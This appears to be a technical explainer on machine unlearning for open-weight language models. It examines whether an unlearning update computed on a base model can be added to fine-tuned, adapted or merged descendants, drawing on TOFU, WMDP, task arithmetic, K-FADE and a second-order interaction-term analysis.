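# Transferring an unlearning update from a base model to its fine-tuned descendants

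## What is an unlearning update, and which descendants of a model still need it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on part of its data. A developer might do this because someone asks for private details to be deleted, or because the model learned something dangerous. Most research deals with a single model that its developer controls. Models with public weights are harder to correct, because thousands of people may already have downloaded them and built their own versions, and repairing the original doesn't change those versions. One possible remedy is to publish the repair as a set of changes to the weights, which people can add to their own versions.

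### Base models and descendants

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures its error (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The information learned from one web page is spread across many weights and mixed with information from the rest of the training data, so nobody can delete the page from the model as they would delete a file.

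The base model is the model that others build on, and θ0 stands for its weights. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, distinguish four ways of building on it. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, usually to improve the model at a particular job. An adapter leaves the base weights frozen and adds small trainable modules. Quantization lowers the numerical precision of the weights so that the model takes less memory. Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. Distillation is a fifth way, in which a new model, the student, trains on the outputs of an existing one and inherits none of its weights. Models produced in any of these ways are descendants of the base. The provider is whoever released the base, and a holder is anyone who has the weights of a descendant and could change them.

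Subtracting the base's weights from those of a fine-tuned descendant gives the fine-tuning vector:

τ = θ(descendant) − θ0

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the change that fine-tuning made to each weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this difference a task vector. Task arithmetic means editing models by adding and subtracting task vectors.

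A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a compact way of writing such a change. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. If W0 is one of them, with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer uses

W = W0 + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with r = 16 adjusts 131,072. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, add some practical detail: a constant usually scales the product BA, and B starts at zero, so that the adapter changes nothing until training begins. Afterwards the holder can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another, or add BA into W0 for good.

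### What unlearning tries to reach

The forget set is the data whose influence the provider wants to remove, and the retain set is data on which the model should behave as before. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model from scratch on everything except the forget set. This produces the retrained reference, which *Unmerge* (2026) treats as the ideal target of an unlearning method. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so unlearning methods adjust the trained weights instead, for instance by raising the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set.

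The unlearning update is the net result of that adjustment:

Δ = θ(unlearned) − θ0

*SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning up an update after unlearning, uses the same definition but restricts it to the main weight matrices. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) considers the unlearning and fine-tuning vectors together, both starting from the same original weights. Because of this common origin, Δ and τ have the same length and their corresponding entries refer to the same weight, so one can add them.

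An older, similar-looking method from Ilharco and colleagues makes a model forget by fine-tuning it on the unwanted material, then subtracting the resulting weight change τ, scaled by λ, from the original weights. Its update is therefore Δ = −λτ. *SoK* (2025) covers this technique in its survey of unlearning methods. Other methods use quite different training, and their updates are not guaranteed to resemble a negated fine-tuning vector.

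### A deletion request after the release

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants their data removed from a language model. Suppose the provider released that model in January. A clinic fine-tuned it in March to draft letters, a hobbyist trained an adapter for it in April, and someone merged the clinic's model with another fine-tune in May. The individual's request arrives in June, and in July the provider finishes the unlearning and replaces the public file with θ0 + Δ.

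The update does not change the clinic's model, whose weights are still θ0 + τ, as they have been since March, without Δ. Nothing in the clinic's letters trained the model to forget the article, so it may well still reproduce it. The same is true of the merge, which also contains the whole of the old base. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) write a merge by task arithmetic as θ0 + Σ λᵢτᵢ, the base plus a weighted sum of the parents' differences from it. A quantized copy is a rounded θ0. A distilled student does not contain θ0, but it may have learned the same details from its teacher's answers.

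The hobbyist's adapter is easy to update if it is still a separate file. Loading it on top of the corrected base gives θ0 + Δ + BA, the same weights as adding the update to the adapted model. If the hobbyist has already merged the adapter into the old weights, someone has to add Δ to the merged weights.

Models built from the July file start with Δ, so they don't initially need correcting, though later training can bring forgotten content back. Averaging the weights of one descendant of the original model and one descendant of the July file gives θ0 + ½Δ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂. The resulting model has the update at half strength, and its name and description may not show this.

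A provider who keeps the weights private doesn't have these problems. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) address this situation in *The WMDP Benchmark*, where they propose unlearning dangerous knowledge before a company serves its model to the public. The company corrects the copy it runs, and if it also hosts customers' fine-tuned versions, it at least knows where they are.

### Three ways to correct an old descendant

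The clinic could redo its fine-tuning on the corrected base. The new model would have the weights θ0 + Δ + τ′, where τ′ differs somewhat from τ because training starts from a different point. This requires the original data, the training code and computing time. Many holders of fine-tuned models have none of these because they downloaded a model someone else fine-tuned. Redoing a merged model is harder still, because each of its parents must be redone first.

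Alternatively, each holder could run an unlearning method on their own descendant, producing θ0 + τ + Δ′, where Δ′ is an update computed for that model. This should fit the descendant best, but it multiplies the work by the number of descendants. It also usually requires the forget set, so the provider would have to send the private article to every holder.

The remaining option is to transfer the update that the provider has already computed:

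θ0 + τ + Δ

This takes one addition per weight, with no training and no data. Ilharco and colleagues note that one can add a task vector to any model of the same architecture, with a scale λ that they choose by testing on held-out data. Their experiments add and subtract fine-tuning vectors, so they are evidence about transferred unlearning updates only by analogy. The provider also computed Δ for θ0, without knowing τ. Only experiments can show whether the forgetting transfers fully to the clinic's model and whether that model still writes good letters afterwards. Choosing λ is also harder than in ordinary task arithmetic, because a holder without the forget set cannot directly measure which scale forgets enough.

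### How many descendants there are

Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, gives the best view of the population. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees through the 1.86 million models the site then hosted. Wei and colleagues found 2,556,240 models there as of 3 February 2026, 750,495 of them with a recorded parent. After discarding faulty links, they counted 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. These categories overlap.

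The true number of descendants must be higher, because naming a parent is optional on Hugging Face. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of its models document no parent. Some of those are original models and some are undeclared descendants. They also built a tool that identifies a model's parent by comparing samples of the model's weights with those of known bases, and it was right for all 13 descendants in their test. The tool cannot detect distillation, because a student's weights are unrelated to its teacher's.

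A model's descendants can have descendants of their own. Granite 3.1, an IBM model in Laufer and colleagues' data, heads a tree of 147 models over five generations. It has only eighteen direct children. Thirteen are quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen have children of their own. A provider who contacted only the developers of those eighteen would miss most of the tree. Some lineages run to nearly 40 generations, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models two or more derivations from their origin receive only 7% of downloads.

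Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day. At that rate, about 6,000 more descendants appear if a provider takes a month to answer a deletion request. Alibaba's own count of Qwen derivatives is over 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). An update computed for one base fits only the descendants of that base, and Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated and slightly lower count, lists 134,553 derivatives of 271 different Qwen bases. In the same table, 94,320 of the Qwen derivatives, about 70%, are adapters. Replacing the old base with the updated one could transfer the update to these models, if their holders kept the adapter separate. Among derivatives of Meta's models, fine-tunes outnumber adapters, 21,056 to 13,225.

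### How researchers score forgetting

TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, is one of two benchmarks used often in this field. It tests whether a model can be made to forget people, using 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. GPT-4 wrote all of this material, so the authors can't have appeared in any model's earlier training. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). Because the dataset is small, they can also produce a retrained reference, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. In a transfer experiment, the model trained on all 200 authors would serve as the base.

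TOFU's main score for forgetting, called forget quality, is based on a truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, this ratio is the average probability the model gives to several false answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded true answer. The ratio is low if the model learned the fact, because it then favours the true answer. Forget quality is the p-value from a standard statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) that compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the retrained reference. A value near 1 means the test found no detectable difference between the two models, while a value below the customary threshold of 0.05 means they differ detectably and the forgetting has failed. A model that had learned everything and forgotten nothing scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% task. A second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the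 retained authors, real authors and general facts, so one very bad result lowers it sharply.

In January 2024, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried achieved a forget quality above 0.05 on the 1% task. By that June, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) had reported 0.99. The benchmark is still widely used, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) shows.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), by Li and colleagues, tests whether a model has forgotten dangerous knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-choice questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks down into roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. An unlearned model should score close to 25%, the result of guessing, and keep its score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. In an early version of the work, with a somewhat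 larger set of questions, Li and colleagues lowered the biology score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model also lost much of its ordinary knowledge of virology, which the MMLU average doesn't reveal. WMDP provides no model retrained without the dangerous data for comparison, so a chance-level score serves as the reference.

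### Forgetting and declining to answer

A model can answer wrongly or refuse to answer and still retain the data in its weights. One of the four methods in the TOFU paper trains the model to answer "I do not know the answer" when asked about an author it is meant to forget. The model can then seem never to have seen the data, while still giving the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to detect this.

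As a different check, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned model's internal activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is better evidence of removal than a low test score, but the knowledge could remain in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

This distinction limits what a holder can get from a transferred update, because Δ contains whatever changes the provider's method made to the base. If the method only trained the base to decline, then adding Δ to the clinic's model can at best make that model decline too, and the traces of the article stay in its weights.

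## Can the update be added directly to a fine-tuned descendant?

Once the provider has published Δ, correcting a descendant takes one multiplication and one addition per weight:

θ(corrected) = θ(descendant) + αΔ

The factor α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1 the descendant receives the whole update, and at α = 0.5 it receives half. A toy model with three weights shows the calculation at α = 1:

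| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Unlearned base | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Update Δ (unlearned base minus base) | −0.3 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Descendant | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Corrected descendant (descendant plus Δ) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The corrected model keeps the descendant's value for weight 2, which only fine-tuning changed, and has the unlearned base's value for weight 3, which only unlearning changed. Fine-tuning and unlearning changed weight 1 in opposite directions, and the corrected model's value of 0.8 appears in none of the other three models. Nobody has trained or tested a model with this combination of weights.

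If a model's outputs depended linearly on its weights, adding Δ would change the descendant's outputs by exactly as much as it changed the base's. They don't, and to a first approximation the discrepancy comes from an interaction term between τ and Δ, which the next section derives. The architectures must also match. Where fine-tuning has added parts, such as an output layer for a classification task, Ilharco and colleagues suggest combining only the shared weights, but they didn't test this.

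### Two ways to compute the update

The provider can run any unlearning algorithm on the base model, as long as it doesn't change the architecture. Gradient ascent, for example, raises the loss on the forget set. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), introduced with the WMDP benchmark, disrupts the model's activations on the forget set while keeping its activations on other text close to their original values.

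The alternative is negation, an older method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight change. Ilharco and colleagues tested this in 2022 on CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels. They subtracted the weight changes for eight image-recognition tasks, one at a time. In the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

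As a control, a random change of the same size in each layer also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. So the direction of the vector caused the forgetting, while the small general loss was about what a random change of that size would cause. Gradient ascent lowered target accuracy to 3.9% but ruined the model, whose ImageNet accuracy fell to 16.3%.

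The method also worked on a language model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. In all these experiments they edited the same base model from which they had computed the vector, so the results show a way to make Δ but not whether it works on other models.

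### Where plain subtraction fails

An image task or a toxic style is a broad target, but most deletion requests are narrow. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, tried to make CLIP forget particular dog breeds while still recognising other breeds and broader groups such as retrievers. Subtraction reduced accuracy on the other breeds only slightly, from 65.6% to 62.4%, but the model still identified the forgotten breeds 36.6% of the time, down from 93.4%. Their own method, which combines a capped form of gradient ascent with penalties for changing other answers, reduced that figure to 2.0%, but accuracy on the other breeds fell to 54.6%.

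Tan and Gong also tried to remove whole groups of breeds. Subtraction reduced the model's accuracy at naming the group from 76.8% to 8.8%, but the model still named the individual breeds in those groups correctly 28.0% of the time. Testing only the group names would therefore have overstated how much the model forgot.

Subtraction can also leave unwanted material behind in language models. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of OPT and Llama 2 models on harmful questions and answers, then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the originals. This did not remove all the harmful knowledge. They then also trained the copies, before subtracting, to give harmful answers that didn't match the question and to drift away from their original answers to harmless questions. Subtracting that drift was meant to push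 the model back towards good behaviour on harmless questions. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they report harmful-answer rates 10 to 19 times lower than those of methods with similar usefulness, including plain subtraction.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that subtraction removes the targeted facts but also many others. They tested it on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and measured extraction strength, which indicates how readily a model reproduces a text. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, extraction strength for the authors to be forgotten fell from 0.726 to 0.059, very close to the retrained reference's 0.064. For the authors to be kept, it fell from 0.737 to 0.207, while the reference scored 0.748. These results suggest that an earlier survey, *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*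 (2024), went too far in concluding that subtraction cannot remove discrete facts or specific sequences of text.

This experiment uses the same arithmetic as a transferred update. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama model on all the invented authors, and separately fine-tuned another copy of the original on only the authors to be forgotten. They computed the vector from the second copy and the original, without using the first copy, and then subtracted it from the first. But the descendant learned about the invented authors during its own fine-tuning, because the original Llama had never seen them. A clinic that fine-tuned an old base has the reverse problem, because its model inherited the unwanted data from that base.

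Some theory helps explain why subtraction can remove too much. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones, using digits whose colour could serve as a clue. They made two versions of this task, A and B, and computed a vector for each. They then added A's vector in full and looked for the multiple of B's vector that best removed B while preserving A.

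When colour was a clue in A but irrelevant in B, subtracting 0.6 of the B vector left accuracy at 95.0% on A and 50.3% on B, which is no better than guessing. When colour gave the same clue in both, the best multiple to subtract was zero, which left accuracy on B at 90.5%. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models: subtraction works when the tasks are unrelated or conflicting, and becomes harder as they become more alike. They report that a test on Phi-1.5, a small language model, supported the theory.

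The theorem does not guarantee that adding Δ would remove the material from the clinic's model. For unrelated tasks, its condition holds even when the multiple is zero and nothing is subtracted. The model in the proof then fails at task B because it never learned that task, but the clinic's model did inherit the material.

Plain negation could also become unstable over several rounds of unlearning, according to work cited in another survey, *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024). A provider that receives a new deletion request every month would need repeated rounds.

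### Improving the subtracted vector

Negation also depends heavily on how the provider does the fine-tuning. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) found that the accuracy left on the forget set varied by up to 15 percentage points with settings such as the learning rate. They therefore fine-tune 10 to 30 copies with different settings. If a weight moved in the same direction in every copy, they average its changes; otherwise they set its change to zero. They then subtract the result as usual. Only 5–10% of the entries are nonzero, so the update would be convenient to publish and would alter fewer of the weights that a descendant has changed. However, they tested only image models and did not try the method on descendants.

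Cai and colleagues instead keep every entry and scale each one separately. For weight i, they multiply the subtracted change by

wᵢ = |fᵢ| / (|fᵢ| + |rᵢ|)

where fᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set with respect to that weight, and rᵢ is the gradient on the retain set. A gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the weight. If a weight has a forget gradient of 3 and a retain gradient of 1, it receives 75% of the subtraction, and with the gradients reversed it receives 25%. In the 1-billion-parameter model this raised extraction strength on the retained authors from 0.207 to 0.376, while the score on the forgotten ones rose only from 0.059 to 0.072. Model utility rose from 0.495 to 0.556, compared with 0.596 for the retrained reference.

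The provider could compute these scaling factors without access to any descendant, since Cai and colleagues computed the gradients on the original model and found that using the fine-tuned one made a negligible difference. However, their retain set was part of the descendant's training data. A provider doesn't have the clinic's letters, so its factors would protect general knowledge better than they protect the clinic's skill. In the same experiments, multiplying the whole vector by a single constant α could give reasonable results, but they were very sensitive to the choice of α.

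*Unmerge*, from September 2026, estimates which part of the total weight change from training came from the forget set, so it doesn't need separate fine-tuning on that set. For each layer, it records the activations that forget and retain examples produce and finds the main directions in which each group varies. It then solves for a small weight change that captures the forget directions and avoids the retain directions. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, its best version scored 0.985 on a measure where 1 means a perfect match with retraining, while plain negation and NegMerge both scored about 0.86.

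In a preliminary TOFU test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, *Unmerge* reached a forget quality of 0.13 with a utility of 0.630, compared with 0.09 and 0.633 for RMU. The method needs the forget examples to have something in common, and it had almost no effect on randomly chosen images. The provider can anticipate this from a score computed before the edit. *Unmerge* does not test adding the estimated change to another descendant.

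### K-FADE: using curvature to limit side effects

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly addresses the transfer of unlearning updates. Its method, K-FADE, is one of the methods that run an algorithm on the base model. It looks for the change in weights, δ, that most raises the loss on the forget set for a fixed amount of change in the model's other behaviour.

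Both quantities have simple approximations when δ is small. If g is the gradient of the forget loss, the gain in that loss is roughly

gᵀδ

K-FADE measures the change in other behaviour by the KL divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities and is zero when they are identical. On the retain set it is roughly

½ δᵀGδ

where G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, describes how sharply the model's predictions on retained text respond to changes in the weights. This is the curvature. There is no term in δ alone because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0.

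The problem is now to maximise gᵀδ while holding δᵀGδ at some fixed value ε². At the best δ, the gradient of the gain must point the same way as the gradient of the constraint, so g is proportional to Gδ, and δ is therefore proportional to G⁻¹g. Choosing the length that satisfies the constraint gives the K-FADE step:

δ = ε G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

A two-weight example shows what the curvature contributes. Suppose both weights affect the forget loss equally, so g = (1, 1), but predictions on retained text are 100 times more sensitive to the first, so G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. To raise the forget loss by one unit, gradient ascent changes each weight by 0.5, with a side effect on retained text of ½(100 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25), or about 12.6. K-FADE changes the first weight by about 0.01 and the second by 0.99, which raises the forget loss by the same amount with a side effect of about 0.5.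 The side effect is about one twenty-fifth as large because K-FADE barely changes the sensitive weight.

G is far too big to store for a real model. A single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would need about 280 trillion entries in G, one for every pair of weights. K-FADE uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's share of G with two small matrices, one describing the activations entering the layer and the other describing the gradients at its output. Here each is only 4,096 by 4,096, so inverting them is feasible. McKinney and colleagues also add a small constant to the diagonal of G, because the inverse is otherwise unstable.

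The full procedure divides the forget set into parts. For each part, it estimates G on the retain set, computes g, and takes one step. Δ is the sum of these steps. K-FADE changes only the feed-forward layers, and in the main experiment only those in layers 3 to 6, so most entries of Δ are zero.

McKinney and colleagues tested whether the formula needs a detailed estimate of curvature. On TOFU, they compared K-FAC with a cruder version that keeps only the diagonal of G and so ignores interactions between weights. The diagonal version also eventually reached a high forget quality, but it did much more damage to the model's utility and its other outputs.

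On WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, they applied K-FADE to Zephyr-7b-β, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They took four steps with biology texts and four with cybersecurity texts, and compared the result with published models unlearned by RMU and by ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model towards harmless but coherent answers. These are the scores before any further fine-tuning or transfer:

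| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench, out of 10 | KL divergence from original (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 6.7 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 5.3 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 2.9 |

MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation, and the last column measures how much its answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions changed. All three methods are about equally effective at unlearning. K-FADE's advantage is in the last column, where its figure is little more than half of RMU's. The derivation predicts this advantage, and it appeared on instructions that were not used to estimate G.

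The update still has side effects, which can be severe within a narrow area. When McKinney and colleagues asked the unlearned model to describe how a virus enters a cell, it produced a string of repeated fragments and brackets. If the clinic added this update to its letter-writing model, the same thing might happen in a letter about a viral infection. On the 10% TOFU task, one K-FADE step gave a high forget quality of 0.85 and a utility of 0.57, close to the retrained reference's 0.61. But the model's answers about authors it should have remembered scored only 0.52 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.98 for the reference.

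### The transfer experiment

McKinney and colleagues define the transfer exactly as above, with α = 1 and a descendant fine-tuned from the original base.

For the experiment they took the original Zephyr model and the three unlearned versions, and trained each for 200 steps with eight examples per step. All the weights were free to change. They repeated this with three kinds of training data:

- Wikitext, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia text;
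- harmless biology papers from WMDP's retain set;
- a small part of the biology forget set itself.

This training alone brought back nearly all of the lost performance on the biology questions. Even training on Wikitext, which has nothing to do with dangerous biology, restored the RMU and ELM models to the original score. K-FADE models retained more of their forgetting after training on Wikitext, but not after training on the biology texts. McKinney and colleagues then added each method's update to the fine-tuned models. The biology scores fell again, even in models that had just been trained on the forget set, and K-FADE's update restored more of the forgetting than the other two.

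It is unclear exactly which fine-tuned models received the update. The model in the definition has never had Δ. This is the clinic's situation, and the corrected weights are θ0 + τ + Δ. The account of the experiment, however, describes fine-tuning the *unlearned* models and then "re-applying" the update. Those models already had Δ when their fine-tuning began, so adding it again gives

θ0 + Δ + τ′ + Δ = θ0 + τ′ + 2Δ

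where τ′ is the change that fine-tuning made to the unlearned model. In the toy example, the total contribution of unlearning to weight 1 would be −0.6 instead of −0.3. McKinney and colleagues did fine-tune the original model as a control, so they had what they needed to test the clinic's case, but they don't report a separate result for it.

This affects how much the clinic can learn from the experiment. Two hundred small training steps may undo the forgetting without removing most of Δ from the weights. If so, the models received Δ a second time while still retaining much of the first addition. Success would then show that the update still moves a model toward forgetting after fine-tuning, which is encouraging, but it would not show that adding Δ once is enough for a descendant of the old base.

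The size of the effect is also uncertain. McKinney and colleagues show the biology scores after transfer in a bar chart without listing the values. They give no MMLU, MT-Bench or KL results for the corrected models, and they didn't test whether those models kept anything useful they had gained from fine-tuning. The clinic therefore couldn't tell from this experiment whether its model would still write good letters. The fine-tuning also used only 1,600 examples, so these models had probably moved less far from their base than many public descendants have.

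It is also uncertain whether curvature is why K-FADE's update transfers better. The step limits the change in the base model's behaviour on the retain set, and its derivation does not cover later fine-tuned models. The three updates may also differ in size or in the layers they change. Repeating the test with updates of equal size, or at several values of α, would help separate these explanations.

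McKinney and colleagues intend the technique for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and keeps the weights. The company can add Δ after each customer's training instead of repeating the unlearning. They say that K-FADE does not protect models with public weights, because anyone who has the weights can reverse the forgetting with a little training. People who have the weights can still choose to add the update, but the provider can't make them do so.

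### Other tests on language models

There is therefore very little direct evidence for language models. The K-FADE experiment covers one 7-billion-parameter model, one subject and three short rounds of fine-tuning, and it may not test the clinic's case at all. The TOFU experiment by Cai and colleagues moves an update from an original model to its descendant and reports both forgetting and utility, but the descendant had learned the unwanted facts in its own fine-tuning. Some work on image models also transfers forgetting, using small adapters.

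There is better evidence that the same arithmetic can transfer skills. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) takes the weight change that fine-tuning made to one version of Llama and adds it to the base model of another version. Adding Llama 3.1's change to the Llama 3.0 base, or the reverse, produced a model that followed instructions well without further training. In many of the tests, it did about as well as the target version's own fine-tuned model.

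A weight change can remain useful on a model other than the one it came from, but forgetting may be harder to transfer than a skill. A model that misses an occasional instruction is still useful, while unlearning can fail if a single phrasing of a prompt still draws out the private detail it was meant to remove.

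## When does the update clash with what the descendant learned by fine-tuning or merging?

Fine-tuning changed the weights of the clinic's model, so the gradient of the loss on the forget set may differ from the base model's. The same Δ can therefore raise that loss by more or less than it did on the base. A second-order expansion shows that the difference depends on the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights.

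### The interaction term

Let L be the loss on the forget set, g its gradient at the base weights, and H its curvature there, meaning the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small change v in the weights,

L(θ0 + v) ≈ L(θ0) + gᵀv + ½vᵀHv

Setting v = Δ gives the effect of the update on the base:

L(θ0 + Δ) − L(θ0) ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

For the descendant, take the expansion at v = τ + Δ and subtract the expansion at v = τ. The terms that contain only τ cancel:

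L(θ0 + τ + Δ) − L(θ0 + τ) ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + τᵀHΔ

The two effects differ by the interaction term, τᵀHΔ. This term is the change fine-tuning made to the slope of the forget loss, Hτ, multiplied by the update, Δ.

Suppose a model has two weights, with H = diag(4, 1) and Δ = (1, 0). The base has memorised the forget set perfectly, so its forget loss is at its minimum of 0 and g = 0.

| Fine-tuning vector τ | Interaction term | Forget loss before Δ | Forget loss after Δ | Rise |
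|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | +2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2 |

The last descendant moved six times as far from the base as the two above it, yet the update works on it exactly as it did on the base, so the direction of a descendant's move can matter more than the distance. For the descendant at (−0.5, 0), the update moves the first weight past the minimum to an equally high point on the other side, which brings no improvement.

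Adding only part of the update would be worse for that descendant. When the update is scaled by α, the forget loss changes by 2α² − 2α, so α = 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.5 and returns the model to the point where it remembers the material best. Matching the base's rise of 2 would take an α of about 1.6. A cautious holder who adds half the update could therefore strengthen the memory, and couldn't directly detect this without the forget set.

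The same algebra applies to the loss on the clinic's letters, with g and H measured on letters. Suppose this loss also has H = diag(4, 1), and fine-tuning took the clinic's model to its minimum at τ = (0.5, 0). Δ moves the base past that minimum to a point equally far on the other side, so the provider would see no change in the letter loss. On the clinic's model, Δ raises the loss from 0 to 2. The interaction term is also 2, so it accounts for all the damage to the new skill. More generally, the interaction term is the part of the damage that the provider cannot detect by testing Δ on the base. If fine-tuning reached a minimum, the total damage is ½ΔᵀHΔ, whatever the provider measured on the base.

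When H has no negative curvature, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of the interaction term to at most √(τᵀHτ) × √(ΔᵀHΔ). An update with little effect on the letters by itself therefore also has a small interaction term there. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) uses the same inequality to bound a cross term in the error of merged models. K-FADE limits an approximation of ΔᵀHΔ on the provider's retain set, which helps the clinic only as far as its letters resemble that set.

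Some of the clash comes from the data and would remain even with a perfect unlearning method. *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (2026) analyses a reference model retrained without the forget examples. It traces the effect of this retraining on retained data to the overlap between the gradients of the forget and retained examples, weighted by the inverse of the curvature.

These formulas are approximations. In *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), a similar expansion for merged models requires smooth losses whose curvature does not change too quickly anywhere in a region containing all the models involved. The remaining error grows with the cube of the distance, so the expansion is least reliable for heavily fine-tuned descendants. *DisTaC* (2025) derives a cross term of the same form for two merged fine-tuning vectors and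 notes that it can be positive or negative.

### Weight disentanglement

The clinic wants a corrected model that responds to prompts about the article as the unlearned base does, and writes letters as its own model does. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the general form of this property weight disentanglement. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x. For τ and Δ, whose relevant inputs must not overlap, the property requires that

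- f(x; θ0 + τ + Δ) = f(x; θ0 + τ) when x is a letter-writing prompt;
- f(x; θ0 + τ + Δ) = f(x; θ0 + Δ) when x is a prompt about the forget set;
- f(x; θ0 + τ + Δ) = f(x; θ0) for every other x.

The same must hold when τ and Δ are scaled within some range. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested pairs of fine-tuning vectors on the image model CLIP, counting how often adding the second vector changed a prediction on images from the first vector's task. This seldom happened near the base weights but became more common once both scales exceeded 1. The property also seems to come from pre-training. Vision models fine-tuned from random weights averaged 48.5% on their individual tasks, but adding their vectors produced a model that scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained one.

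One way to get closer to disentanglement is tangent-space fine-tuning, which trains a linear approximation of the model:

f_lin(x; θ0 + τ) = f(x; θ0) + J(x)τ

The Jacobian, J(x), measures how sensitive each output is to each weight at θ0. In this approximation, the effects of two weight changes on the outputs add up, but Δ could still add something unwanted to the letters. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) show in *Mastering Task Arithmetic* that to keep the two changes from interfering with each other, J(x)Δ must also be zero on letter prompts and J(x)τ must be zero on prompts about the forget set.

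This condition also explains what the interaction term contains. For a squared-error loss on the linear model, H is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the forget set, so

τᵀHΔ = average of (J(x)τ) · (J(x)Δ)

For each forget prompt, the product compares how fine-tuning changed the output with how the update changes it. If fine-tuning did not change those outputs, the interaction is zero, no matter how much the weights changed. If fine-tuning changed them in the opposite direction from Δ, the interaction is negative and the forgetting weakens.

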